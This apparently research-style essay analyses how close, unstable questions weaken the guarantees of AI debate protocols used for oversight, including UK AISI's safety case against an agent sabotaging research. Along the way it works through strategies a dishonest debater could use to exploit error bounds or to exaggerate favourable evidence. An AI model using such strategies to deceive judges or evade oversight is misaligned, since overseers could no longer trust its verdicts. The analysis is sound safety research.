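The 2023 theorem on random judges applies only if the computation under debate accepts with probability above 2/3 or below 1/3. But the inequalities in the proof by Brown-Cohen and colleagues hold for every acceptance probability. If the computation accepts with probability a, an honest Alice wins at least a fraction 0.96 × (a − 1/150) of her debates, and against an honest Bob she wins at most a fraction 0.96a + 0.066.

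| Computation accepts | Honest Alice wins at least | Honest Bob holds Alice to at most |
|---|---|---|
| 67% of the time | 63% | 71% |
| 60% | 57% | 64% |
| 55% | 52% | 59% |
| 50% | 47% | 55% |
| 45% | 43% | 50% |
| 40% | 38% | 45% |

These limits change smoothly with a and don't jump at 1/3 or 2/3. An honest Alice still wins more than half the time if a is above 0.527, and an honest Bob does if a is below 0.452. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result then gives the right answer, but it takes many more debates than usual. At a = 0.55, Alice may win as few as 52.2% of them. Hoeffding's inequality then guarantees a 95% chance that the majority is right only after about 3,100 debates, compared with 150 when she wins 60%.

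When a is between 0.452 and 0.527, repeating the debate can make the wrong answer more likely to win. Suppose a is 0.49 and the question is whether the computation accepts more than half the time. The answer is no, but the proof guarantees only that a dishonest Alice wins at most 53.7% of debates. If she could reach that limit, she would win the majority of 150 debates about 80% of the time, and more debates would raise her chances further. The proof doesn't show that any strategy can reach the limit, but it doesn't rule one out. It also doesn't rule out a dishonest Bob who usually defeats a true claim when a is 0.51.

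The same problem affects training. The 2023 paper justifies training by self-play by arguing that the debater with the right answer always has the larger expected payoff. This may not hold when a is close to one half, and nothing in the protocol ensures that the errors are cautious ones.

### False claims still fail in prover-estimator debate

In prover-estimator debate, completeness depends on stability but soundness doesn't. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say they require stability "only for usefulness, not safety." If Alice can find only unstable arguments for a true claim, Bob may be able to defeat them the same way he defeats false ones. They explain that the protocol can't distinguish true from false arguments of this kind, so it rejects both.

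An honest Alice can lose heavily by defending an unstable claim. Suppose there are three splits and a ρ of 3, but only five of nine parts are true at every split. The honest strategy in the completeness proof is to say "too low" about every true claim. Bob can agree that the main claim is true, then say at each split that exactly one of the five true parts is false, which would remove the majority. Alice gains 0.01 from the opening draw and 0.2 from the judge's final answer but loses 0.39 at the splits, for a net loss of 0.18. A stable question earns her only 1/81, so she needs about 15 of them to make up for this loss.

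She can avoid the loss by saying "about right" at every step. Her reward at each split and from the judge is then always zero, and the opening draw can add to her reward but never reduce it. But playing this way gives her no incentive to choose the right answer. Bob can give a probability of 0 to whichever answer she chooses, so the right answer gains her no more than the wrong one.

The protocol also gives Alice no way to decline a question, because she has to start by saying that the claim is true or false. A developer who wants the system to say "I can't establish this" has to add a rule for when it should. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest looking at Alice's average payoff, which falls below a known level if she can't find stable arguments she knows how to defend. A low average would show that something was wrong with a large batch of questions, but not which answers to discard, because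 the rewards from single debates are too noisy to reveal a signal of 1/81.

The soundness guarantee also holds only on average. If its small error η is about 0.0006, Alice could gain a whole point on one false claim in every 1,620, and nothing on the others, and still stay within the limit. That may be acceptable for thousands of routine decisions, but not if the one false claim is that a dangerous plan is safe.

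### Making the rejection explicit

The protocol from Li and colleagues removes both weaknesses. Alice states an answer for every part, and Bob calculates ρ from those answers. If ρ is above the agreed limit, she loses at once. A developer can therefore tell from the debate's record whether she lost because her argument was too fragile or because the judge caught her lying, and can treat the first outcome as "no answer".

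The guarantee also covers each false claim separately. With three splits and a limit of 3, every debate exposes a false claim with probability at least 1/27, so 80 debates expose it with 95% probability. Bob doesn't have to adapt to Alice's strategy, whereas in prover-estimator debate the estimator that limits her depends on how she plays. A limit of 5 would allow majorities of 5 of 9 but would require 373 debates for the same confidence. Each debate can end with a question to the judge, and the whole tree contains only 729 such questions.

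Honesty is the best strategy in this protocol if the claim has a stable enough argument. If it doesn't, Alice has a reason to exaggerate. Suppose the limit is 3 and five of nine parts are true. If Alice reports five, she loses for certain. If she reports six, she passes the sensitivity check, and Bob has a 1 in 6 chance of picking the part she lied about. She can then defend that part with further lies, which may reduce the chance of exposure to 1 in 54 per debate. She would have up to a 22% chance of surviving 80 debates.

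The debater's conclusion is true, so a verdict for her would be correct, but anyone who reads the debate will wrongly think that two-thirds of the evidence is favourable, when only five-ninths is. A rule that rejects fragile arguments gives a debater with a true claim near the threshold an incentive to make it look further from the threshold than it is.

### When rejecting a true claim is dangerous

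"Usefulness, not safety" is right only if a safe course of action is available when the debate establishes nothing, and people take it.

Suppose a developer tests a plan in 1,000 simulated scenarios and considers it too risky if it causes harm in more than 1% of them, or at least 11. The plan causes harm in 12. The claim "this plan's risk is above 1%" is true, but two errors among the 12 harmful scenarios would overturn it, so its ρ is 12/2, or 6. A debate set up for a ρ of 4 doesn't guarantee that an honest debater can establish the claim. If the developer goes ahead unless someone proves the plan too risky, rejecting the claim lets a dangerous plan through.

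The developer can reverse the burden of proof and go ahead only if a debater establishes that the risk is at most 1%. That claim is false here, so soundness should prevent a debater from establishing it, even with an unstable argument. A failed debate then stops the plan. But the reversal also makes safe plans very hard to approve. Even if a plan causes no harm in any of 1,000 scenarios, 11 errors would overturn the claim that it is safe, which gives a ρ of 1,000/11, or about 91. If a few scenarios are harmful, ρ is even higher. For a low threshold t, the claim that a risk is below t has a ρ of at least about 1/t, so strict safety standards are particularly hard to meet by counting cases.

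A debater might have a better argument than a count of scenarios. For example, showing that the plan can't write to any live system may be enough to establish that it is safe. But if counting is the only argument available and ρ is 4, the first rule is unsafe in close cases, and no plan is guaranteed approval under the second.

Stopping can be dangerous too. If the plan is to repair a security flaw that attackers are already using, a debate that blocks the repair leaves the flaw open. A debate used to monitor whether an AI system is currently sabotaging its work has a similar problem, since shutting the system down may do harm and leaving it running may do more. The developer then has to weigh wrongly stopping against wrongly continuing, and a guarantee against only one of these errors isn't enough to decide what to do.

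A system that often declines to answer may also lose out to one that doesn't. In a discussion under UK AISI's safety case, published as a forum post, Geoffrey Irving considers a related restriction, on questions where human judges can't be relied on. Irving accepts that this would limit what people could use the system for. The limit is tolerable only if success doesn't depend on perfect solutions, which might be needed, for example, to gain an edge in a contest between AI systems. The same condition applies to a system that declines close questions.

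### A blank box in the safety case

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* relies on the distinction between usefulness and safety. It outlines an argument that debate training would stop an AI agent from sabotaging the research it does inside an AI company. In a footnote, it explains that for unstable questions "the protocol will simply return no answer," so instability doesn't lead to false outputs. It adds that the protocol wouldn't be very useful if a large fraction of the relevant questions were unstable.

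In the forum version, UK AISI compares debate with an imaginary process called M, which would explore every possible argument and counterargument and have a simulated human judge assess every branch. M would take far too much computation to run, so debate is meant to reach the same answers with less. But training can only approach the ideal strategies, so the system will reproduce M with small errors. The safety case therefore needs a claim that M is stable, meaning that small errors don't change its answers. UK AISI wasn't sure how to support this claim and left the evidence box for it blank.

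The post suggests two ways around the problem. One is to require only that the system be honest, rather than accurate. The other is to replace M with a more stable process, but the developer would then have to show that the two processes give nearly the same answers. That is difficult when the vote is close, for the same reasons that limit the use of extra evidence.

The sketch does choose a safe default for one important decision, whether to use a research paper written by the agent. A "checker" version of the model first debates questions such as whether the paper contains untrue claims, and the developers use the paper only if it passes every debate in a series. A debate that establishes nothing should therefore prevent them from using the paper.

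This default matters a great deal for the question about untrue claims. Suppose a paper makes 200 claims and one is false. The argument that it contains an untrue claim has a ρ of 1 but, as with the hidden prime factors, Alice can't use it unless she knows which claim is false. If nobody can find the false claim, a rule that accepts every paper unless a debater proves an error would accept this one. Under the sketch's rule, a debate set up for a ρ much lower than 200 can't guarantee that a flawless paper will pass, because the argument that all 200 claims are true has a ρ of 200.

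### How many unstable cases the equilibrium theorem allows

In Theorem 6.2 of the July 2026 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove a result about the debaters that training should produce. (The 2023 theorem on random judges has the same number.) The result concerns a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player, here Alice, commits to a strategy and the other chooses the best reply. In an approximate equilibrium, neither debater can gain more than a small amount α by changing strategy.

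For an error level ε and d splits, the theorem requires α to be below ε/ρ^(d+1) and Bob to have enough computation to keep η at or below that level. Alice's arguments may be unstable on at most a fraction ε/ρ^(d+1) of questions, and she may be unable to answer the subclaims on at most the same fraction. If these conditions hold, she answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly.

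The permitted share of unstable questions is very small. Suppose each question is a majority vote over nine pieces of evidence, and every count from 0 to 9 favourable pieces is equally likely. Suppose also that there are three splits, ρ is 3, ε is 0.05, and only the top vote can be close. The theorem allows an unstable share of 0.05/81, or about 0.0006. But questions with 4 or 5 favourable pieces are unstable when ρ is 3, and they make up 0.2 of all questions, more than 300 times the permitted share. Even if the theorem did apply, it would guarantee only that Alice was right 75% of the time.

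The limit is so strict because the proof assumes that Alice contests every question. She could lose a whole point on an unstable question, while she gains only 1/81 on a stable one. A few unstable questions could therefore cancel everything she gains by honesty.

Changing ρ trades the unstable share against the reward gap:

| ρ | Counts covered, out of 9 | Unstable share | Share tolerated at ε = 0.05 | Reward gap |
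|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0, 1, 8, 9 | 0.6 | 0.003 | 1/16 |
| 2.33 | 0–2, 7–9 | 0.4 | 0.002 | 1/30 |
| 3 | 0–3, 6–9 | 0.2 | 0.0006 | 1/81 |
| 5 | All | 0 | 0.00008 | 1/625 |

Only ρ = 5 meets the theorem's condition. It covers every count but cuts the reward gap from 1/81 to 1/625. Training also has to come almost eight times closer to equilibrium, and the limit on Bob's computation rises about sixtyfold.

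### A gentler bound

Brown-Cohen and colleagues don't give a bound for larger shares of unstable questions, but a small change to their proof yields one. Suppose Alice can recognise unstable questions. She contests the stable ones as before, and on the unstable ones she says "about right" throughout, which protects her from any loss. Let u be the share of questions that are unstable, and let γ be the share of all questions that she answers wrongly at equilibrium. For now, assume she can answer every subclaim in the stable questions.

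The honest strategy just described earns her at least (1 − u)/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever Bob does. By soundness, which doesn't need stability, her equilibrium strategy earns at most (1 − γ)/ρ^(d+1) + η + α. The extra α is there because Bob's reply is only approximately the best one. At equilibrium, she can't gain more than α by switching to the honest strategy, so

(1 − u)/ρ^(d+1) ≤ (1 − γ)/ρ^(d+1) + η + 2α.

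Multiplying by ρ^(d+1) and rearranging gives

γ ≤ u + (η + 2α) × ρ^(d+1) < u + 3ε,

since η equals ε/ρ^(d+1) and α is smaller than that.

The bound is reasonable at both extremes. If no question is unstable, the error rate is below 3ε. The published 5ε is higher because it allows for some unstable questions and some that Alice can't answer. When ρ is 3, allowing for the theorem's small share of unanswerable questions would add at most about 1.5ε to the 3ε. If every question is unstable, the bound exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing.

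In the nine-piece example, the limit on errors is 0.2 + 0.15, or 35%. This guarantee is weak, but it worsens only in proportion to the unstable share. The published theorem, by contrast, stops applying once that share passes 0.0006. Reducing ε to 0.01 lowers the limit to 23%, but no further reduction can bring it below 20%, because the bound allows Alice to be wrong on every unstable question.

Alice can sometimes do better than break even on unstable questions. Suppose only the top vote is close, with five of nine pieces favourable, and a ρ of 3 covers both splits below it. If Bob's first estimate is at least 0.6, Alice can accept it and earn at least 0.6/81 on average from the opening draw. If his estimate is lower, she can contest it and still earn at least 0.6/81, even if he tells the worst lies he can in the later rounds. She therefore earns at least 60% of the usual reward for a right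 answer to a close question, and the same argument as before limits the error rate to 0.4u + 3ε. With ε at 0.05, the limit is 23% instead of 35%.

The difference matters for the safety case, which assumes that every error does the worst possible harm and so depends on whether the agent could make enough errors to sabotage its research. Suppose the agent makes 1,000 decisions, ε is 0.01, and a fifth of the decisions are unstable. By the simpler bound, up to 230 may be wrong. If the system could identify the 200 unstable ones and decline them, at most about 30 errors would remain. The argument therefore relies heavily on the claim that unstable questions "return no answer", and a developer would have to show that the system declines them.

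### Every vote in the tree has to be stable

The discussion so far has allowed only the top vote to be close, but the definition of stability covers every point that the debate might visit. Three nine-way splits produce a tree with 1 + 9 + 81 = 91 votes. Bob can steer the debate towards almost any of them, because an honest Alice pursues whichever part he has misjudged most.

If each of the 91 votes independently has a 20% chance of being close, the chance that none is close is 0.8^91, or about one in 660 million. Almost every question then counts as unstable, and the gentler bound guarantees nothing. To keep the share of unstable questions at 20%, each vote could have only a 0.25% chance of being close. To meet the condition in the published theorem, that chance would have to be about seven in a million.

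Setting ρ to 5 solves the problem in this example, because no majority of nine can have a higher ρ anywhere in the tree. This depends on the votes being small. A majority of 99 can have a ρ of 50, which with three splits gives a reward gap of 1/6,250,000.

The gentler bound also requires Alice to recognise an unstable question before the first split. If she contests the early splits and stops at a close vote, she may already have lost reward that she could have recovered only in later rounds. To be sure the whole tree is stable, she would have to examine all 91 votes, which means answering 819 subclaims. That amounts to the full computation, which prover-estimator debate was supposed to let the debaters avoid.

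Training might teach Alice an easier method. She loses reward when she contests unstable questions, so she could learn to recognise the kinds of question that tend to be unstable. The bound would then hold with a small addition for her mistakes, although each missed question could have a large effect. UK AISI lists whether stability is a real problem in practice as a question for future experiments.

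## Can the question be asked in a way that needs less margin?

The question can be asked in a way that needs less margin, but only if people will accept something other than a reliable yes or no at one fixed threshold. A cleverer protocol wouldn't remove the difficulty with the original question, because the lower bound that Li and colleagues proved for close votes applies to any protocol that can query human judgement but can't inspect how it works. How much people lose by changing the question depends on how much a wrong verdict would have harmed them.

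### What a wrong verdict costs

Suppose a hospital can buy a programme for $1 million, and two debaters argue about whether it is worth more than that. If it is worth $1.01 million and the hospital wrongly declines, the hospital loses $10,000. If it is worth $3 million, the same mistake costs $2 million. The loss is the difference between the programme's value and the $1 million threshold, so a mistake costs at most m when the value is within m of the threshold.

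Losses have this form whenever the threshold is a break-even point. Take the plan that causes harm in 12 of 1,000 simulated scenarios, against a limit of 1%. If the developer chose 1% because the plan would bring in $1 million and the harm would cost $100 million, wrongly approving the plan loses $200,000 on average. (An average is little comfort if the harm is irreversible.)

When the loss is proportional to the margin, a fixed number of judgements can keep the expected loss small in every case. By Hoeffding's inequality, the majority of n judgements has an expected loss of at most m × e^(−2nm²), where m is the margin. This bound is largest when m is 1/(2√n), at about 0.3/√n, so 920 judgements keep the expected loss below 0.01 at any margin. By contrast, no number of judgements keeps the error rate below 5% at every margin. The loss from bias is also limited. A judge who leans by 0.02 towards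 the wrong side may get every case within 0.02 of the threshold wrong, but the loss from each mistake is at most 0.02.

None of this helps if the verdict triggers a fixed consequence. If a contract pays a developer $100 million when a system scores above 50, the difference between 49.9 and 50.1 is worth $100 million.

An all-or-nothing training reward is also a fixed consequence. Elasky and colleagues studied debate as a source of such rewards, with a weaker judge labelling a stronger model's answers. Suppose training uses 100 pairs of answers. In 20 pairs the better answer is better by 0.6, and in the other 80 by only 0.02. The judge gets all the clear pairs right but prefers long answers, so it picks the better answer in only 40% of the close pairs. If each win adds a point and each loss subtracts one, the better answers gain 20 points from the clear pairs but lose 16 on the close ones,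 finishing just 4 ahead out of a possible 100. If the points were weighted by the difference in quality, the better answers would finish 11.7 ahead out of a possible 13.6.

Nobody knows the differences in quality beforehand, so nobody can apply these weights directly. A random threshold applies them automatically.

### Drawing the threshold at random

Someone first fixes the answer to be judged, whose value v is unknown, and then draws a threshold t uniformly from 0 to 1. The debate is about whether v is above t. The correct verdict is yes with probability v, so if yes counts as 1 and no as 0, the average correct verdict is v. If two answers are compared with the same threshold, only the better one passes when t falls between their values, which happens with probability equal to the difference between those values.

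The random threshold lands within m of v with probability at most 2m. Suppose v is 0.51 and the debate is unreliable whenever the margin is below 0.05. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, the debate could give the wrong verdict every time. With a random threshold, the debate returns yes between 46% and 56% of the time, even if it gets every close case wrong.

The same method works for a vote over nine pieces of evidence. If five are favourable and the claim needs five, ρ is 5, which is too high for a debate set up for a ρ of 3. If the threshold is instead chosen at random from 1 to 9, with each number equally likely, only 5 and 6 are too close to the count, and the other seven are stable. Whatever the count, at most two of the nine thresholds are too close. With five favourable pieces, the correct verdict is yes for five of the nine thresholds, which equals the share of favourable evidence.

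Random thresholds also remove the planner's reason to stop just past the pass mark. If the developer draws t after the planner has finished, every 0.01 improvement raises the chance of passing by 0.01.

The idea comes from computer science. Saks and Zhou (1999), in *BP HSPACE(S) ⊆ DSPACE(S^3/2)*, used random shifts to reduce the memory needed to replace a randomised computation with a deterministic one. They computed in stages and used the same random string in each. Reusing the string is risky if the result passed from one stage to the next depends on it, so they shifted each result by a random amount and rounded it, which almost always removes the dependence. *Approximating Iterated Multiplication of Stochastic Matrices in Small Space* develops an improved version of this "shift and truncate" step.

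Researchers on replicable learning use random shifts to make two analyses of different samples give the same output. To estimate an average, the method described in *On the Computational Landscape of Replicable Learning* (2024) divides the number line into equal intervals, shifts them all by a random amount, and reports the midpoint of the interval that contains the estimate. With fixed boundaries halfway between von Neumann's signal levels, 0.549 became 0.5 and 0.551 became 0.6. If intervals 0.1 wide are shifted randomly, a boundary separates these two numbers only 2% of the time.

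*Reproducibility in Learning* (Impagliazzo, Lei and colleagues, 2022) also draws a cutoff at random. Suppose two teams take separate samples from a large collection and list every item that makes up at least 10% of it. An item at almost exactly 10% may appear on only one list. Now suppose both teams use the same cutoff, drawn at random between 9% and 11%. At most 11 items can be large enough to fall near it. If the teams measure each item's share to within 0.01 percentage points, they can disagree about an item only when the cutoff lands within 0.01 points of its true share, which is a strip 0.02 points wide. The 11 strips cover at most 0.22 of the 2 points, so the lists match at least 89% of the time.

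Drawing the threshold t at random makes each verdict noisy. A plan with a quality of 0.9 fails one time in ten, and a plan with a quality of 0.1 passes just as often, so a single verdict is a poor basis for a single decision. Estimating a plan's quality v to within 0.01 with 95% confidence could take 18,400 debates. The noise matters less in training, which averages over many questions. Over 1,000 questions, the average reward typically differs from the average value by no more than about 0.016. If t is drawn from a narrower range, such as 0.4 to 0.6, very good plans always pass and very bad ones always fail, but t lands within 0.01 of a middling plan's quality 10% of the time instead of 2%.

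Exact agreement between runs also takes many samples. If two runs may disagree at most a fraction r of the time, even on coins with margins smaller than τ, then finding which way a coin with margin τ leans takes on the order of 1/(τ²r²) flips instead of the usual 1/τ², as Impagliazzo and colleagues proved. Limiting disagreement to 10% of the time therefore multiplies the number of flips by about 100. *Replicable Composition* (2026) extends this to a series of threshold questions and shows that answering k of them takes on the order of k² times as many samples as answering one.

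When a debate splits its claim several times, a random threshold for the top vote gives the right average, but random thresholds for the votes beneath it change the question. Suppose a claim has nine parts, and five of nine pieces of evidence support each part. All nine parts are true by majority vote, but only about five would come out true with a random threshold for each part. Random thresholds therefore don't solve the problem of close votes lower in the tree.

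No debate theorem was written for random thresholds, but the equilibrium theorem for prover-estimator debate concerns questions drawn from a distribution, and the threshold t can be part of the question. However, too many questions can still be unstable. In the nine-piece example, the share of unstable questions falls from 100% to 22% when every count is five, which is still hundreds of times more than the theorem allows.

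### Allowing "too close to call"

A judge who is allowed to decline to decide can avoid many mistakes. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, studied this option for systems that recognise patterns, such as printed characters. The best rule is to decline whenever the chance of error exceeds the penalty for declining divided by the penalty for an error. Bartlett and Wegkamp (2008) give the example of diagnosing a tumour, where a mistake has severe consequences and a doubtful case should go to an expert.

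Suppose a wrong verdict costs $100,000 and an expert review, which always finds the right answer, costs $20,000. The judge should decline to rule and send the case to review when the chance of error is above 20%. If the probability that yes is correct is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across cases, the judge declines 60% of them and gets 4% of all cases wrong. A judge who had to rule on every case would get 25% wrong. Allowing the judge to decline lowers the average cost per case from $25,000 to $16,000, of which $12,000 is for reviews.

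A third verdict creates two new thresholds, one between "no" and "too close" and another between "too close" and "yes". These do less harm than the original threshold if the band between them is wide enough. Suppose a debate is reliable whenever the margin is at least 0.05, and the question is whether v is above 0.5. The developer can hold two debates, one about whether v is above 0.45 and one about whether it is above 0.55. If both answers are yes, the verdict is "yes", if both are no, the verdict is "no", and otherwise it is "too close".

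| True value | Above 0.45? | Above 0.55? | Possible verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38 | No | No | Below |
| 0.47 | Unreliable | No | Below, or too close |
| 0.50 | Yes | No | Too close |
| 0.53 | Yes | Unreliable | Too close, or above |
| 0.62 | Yes | Yes | Above |

Apart from the small error rate of the debates themselves, the method never answers "below" for a value above 0.5 or "above" for a value below 0.5. This holds for any protocol that is reliable on both sides outside a known margin. The method requires a second debate and gives no clear verdict for some values between 0.4 and 0.6.

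Statisticians have a related method that doesn't need a third verdict. *A Single-Sample Multiple Decision Procedure for Ranking Means of Normal Populations* (Bechhofer, 1954) showed how to choose a sample size when only differences above a certain size matter. Smaller differences fall in what statisticians now call an indifference zone. Suppose ratings of two plans have a standard deviation of 10 points. To pick the better plan with 95% probability whenever it is at least 5 points better, 22 ratings of each plan are enough. If a difference of 1 point mattered, it would take 542 of each.

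Bechhofer's guarantee doesn't apply when the best plan leads by less than 5 points. With two plans this hardly matters, because either choice is then within 5 points of the best. With three plans it might matter, because the second could be 2 points behind the best, leaving no guarantee against selecting a third that is 8 points behind. Fabian (1962), in *On Multiple Decision Methods for Ranking Population Means*, strengthened the guarantee so that, with the same probability, the selected plan is within the chosen distance of the best one, however the plans are spaced.

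A debater may gain by claiming that a clear case is close. If a draw scores zero and a loss scores minus one, a debater who expects to lose will always ask for a draw. If "too close" means that a plan doesn't go ahead, the plan's opponent only has to create doubt. So a debater who says a case is close should have to defend that claim. In the two-debate version, the claim is that v lies between 0.45 and 0.55. If v is 0.8, the other debater can refute the claim with a margin of 0.25.

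In the protocol of Li and colleagues, which has a proof, only Bob gains when the value is close to the threshold, because Alice loses if the argument is fragile. Bob can't make up the fragility, because he has to calculate the sensitivity from Alice's answers.

### Debating a number with a tolerance

The developer can ask for v itself, instead of whether v is above 0.5, and accept any figure that is close enough. Doubly-efficient debate already does this, with a proof, for the probability that a rater says yes. With a tolerance of 0.05, about 3,700 judgements are enough to accept a stated probability that is off by less than 0.025 and reject one off by more than 0.075, each with probability at least 98%. Between those limits the figure may be accepted or rejected, and either result is acceptable for an error of about 0.05.

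A tolerance removes the incentive to be more accurate than it requires. Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2025) make this point about competing systems in *Refereed Learning*. If a referee can't detect differences smaller than η, a system with error η has at least an even chance of beating a perfect one, so it has no incentive to improve.

Scoring debaters by distance keeps some incentive at every level of accuracy, but the details matter. Kovařík and Carey's rule, which rewards the debater nearer to the judge's estimate, works smoothly if the judge states a number. If the judge gives a single yes or no, counted as 1 or 0, the threshold comes back. Suppose 51% of raters would say yes and a debater reports r. Its average distance from one rater's answer is

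0.51 × (1 − r) + 0.49 × r = 0.51 − 0.02r,

which is smallest when r is 1. If 49% of raters would say yes, the best report is 0. The debater should therefore jump from one extreme to the other as v passes one half. Squaring the distance solves this, because 0.51(1 − r)² + 0.49r² is smallest when r is 0.51.

Scoring by squared distance doesn't make it easier to tell 0.49 from 0.51. If the true share is 0.51 and the debaters report those two figures, each rater's answer moves the score by 0.02 toward one debater or the other, while the honest debater's average advantage is only 0.0004. It takes about 6,800 answers for the honest debater to be ahead with 95% probability, as many as it takes to settle the threshold question. But a debater who reports 0.49 now loses only 0.0004 per answer on average, instead of a whole debate, so the incentive to correct such a small error is weak.

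Prover-estimator debate, a protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, also has a proof, but its estimates express uncertainty about claims that are either true or false. The theorem doesn't cover a debate whose final answer is a quantity, such as the quality of an essay.

Whoever receives the estimate may still have to act on it. If the pass mark for an essay is 0.5, an estimate of 0.51 with a tolerance of 0.05 doesn't show whether the essay passed. When the consequence still depends on the pass mark, asking for an estimate only moves the close case from the debate to the decision that follows it.

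### Picking the nearer of two offers

Labour arbitrators have a procedure much like a debate over a number. In 1966 the economist Carl Stevens proposed that each side in a pay dispute submit a final offer and that the arbitrator choose one of the two. An extreme demand is likely to lose under this rule. Meth (1999) explains in *Final Offer Arbitration* that the aim is to make each side bargain in good faith and submit an offer the arbitrator will find reasonable.

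Farber and Bazerman (1986), in *The General Basis of Arbitrator Behavior*, modelled the arbitrator as choosing the offer closest to the award he or she considers appropriate. They tested the model on practising arbitrators' decisions in 25 hypothetical cases, and the results strongly supported it.

A judge in an AI debate could do the same. Suppose one debater says that an essay is worth 0.40 and the other says 0.62. The judge only has to decide which offer is nearer to the true value, v, which is easy if v is 0.60. But this means deciding whether v is above the midpoint, 0.51, so there is still a threshold, and the debaters' offers determine where it is. If v is 0.505, the right choice is 0.40, and if v is 0.515, it is 0.62.

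A mistake near the midpoint does little harm to accuracy. If v is 0.515 and the judge picks 0.40 instead of 0.62, the result is off by 0.115 instead of 0.105. In general, for a value between the two offers, a wrong choice increases the error by twice the value's distance from the midpoint. But the wrong choice still changes the result by 0.22, so anything that depends on the result, such as a payment or a reward, jumps as well.

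The distance between the offers depends on what the debaters want. If they care only about being chosen, both should name the figure they expect the judge to favour. Their offers are then close together, so the judge's choice hardly affects the result, but it still decides who receives the whole reward. If one debater gains from a high figure and the other from a low one, each accepts a lower chance of winning in exchange for a more favourable result if it wins. Farber (1980), in *An Analysis of Final-Offer Arbitration*, worked out the equilibrium and found that the offers move apart as the two sides become less certain of the arbitrator's preferences.

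For example, suppose that both debaters are indifferent to risk and expect the judge's value to follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 0.04. Their equilibrium offers are then 0.10 apart, and the midpoint between them is at the centre of the curve, where the judge's value is most likely to be. The judge's value falls within 0.01 of that midpoint in about 20% of cases. So with opposed debaters, this procedure tends to put the threshold where close cases are most common.

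Other studies also suggest that final-offer arbitration suits debate poorly. Samuelson (1991) modelled disputants who each have private information about the case and concluded that the outcomes are only "crudely responsive" to its merits. Fluet and Gabuthy (2014), in *Conventional versus Final-Offer Arbitration*, compared the procedure with ordinary arbitration, in which the arbitrator can set any award. In their model, the parties spend less on misrepresenting the case when the arbitrator must pick an offer, but the award is less accurate. They favour ordinary arbitration when accuracy is highly valuable, as it is in debate. Final offers appeal partly because they encourage people to settle, but AI debaters on assigned sides have nothing to settle. In these models, the judge doesn't need the debaters' help to understand the question, so the results may not hold for debate.

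### Comparing two models with two provers

Refereed learning is the closest thing to a proof for choosing between two candidates. Canetti and colleagues consider a referee who must choose the more accurate of two AI models, with help from two competing provers, at least one of whom is honest. In their example, the models predict how proteins interact. Checking one prediction takes an expensive laboratory experiment, so the referee wants to run as few as possible.

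The referee must, with probability at least 1 − β, choose a model whose loss (its average error) is at most α times the better model's loss, plus η. It therefore doesn't have to find the better model when the two are nearly equal. The table shows the results, with an example in which the better model has a loss of 1%, ε is 0.1 and η is 0.01.

| Version | Limit on the chosen model's loss | Limit in the example |
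|---|---|---|
| All mistakes count equally | (1 + ε) × the better loss | 1.1% |
| Mistakes differ in size | (3 + ε) × the better loss | 3.1% |
| All mistakes count equally, fixed tolerance | The better loss + η | 2% |
| All mistakes count equally, both kinds of tolerance | (1 + ε) × the better loss + η | 2.1% |

In every version, the referee can manage with a single experiment if the provers can find out the true answers themselves.

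The first version gains precision by changing which cases the referee looks at. Suppose one model is wrong on 1.0% of proteins and the other on 1.2%. The difference of 0.2 percentage points is very hard to detect in a random sample, but the referee needs to consider only the proteins on which the models disagree. If the models never make a mistake on the same protein, they disagree on 2.2% of proteins, and the worse model is wrong on 54.5% of those (1.2/2.2). The margin grows from 0.2 to 4.5 percentage points, and about 725 samples are enough for 95% confidence. If the models share many of their mistakes, the margin is even larger.

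These disagreements may be too rare for the referee to find, so the provers have to supply them. A dishonest prover might supply a misleading selection. To prevent this, the referee picks a random position in an ordered list of all the disagreements and asks the provers which protein is there. A prover's answer is correct only if the right number of disagreements come before that protein in the list. The referee checks that number by repeated halving, as in the debate over Alice's count of favourable studies.

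The referee then asks both provers for the true answer on each sampled protein. The first time they differ, the referee runs the experiment, learns which prover lied, and relies on the other from then on.

To get this precision, the provers generally need exponential time to find all the disagreements. Canetti and colleagues show that a faster general method would also solve problems that computer scientists believe to be exponentially hard. The versions with a fixed tolerance η don't need exponential time. The provers check on the order of 1/η² true answers in the third version and only about 1/ε² in the fourth, where the number doesn't depend on η. An efficient protocol is also possible in special cases, such as models that depend on only a few known features of the input.

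Canetti and colleagues describe the methods and goals of AI debate as very different from theirs. Human judgement would also break an important step in their method, where a single experiment exposes the liar because the experiment always gives the same answer. If the true answer is what most raters would say, and only 51% would say it, asking one rater identifies the honest prover 51% of the time.
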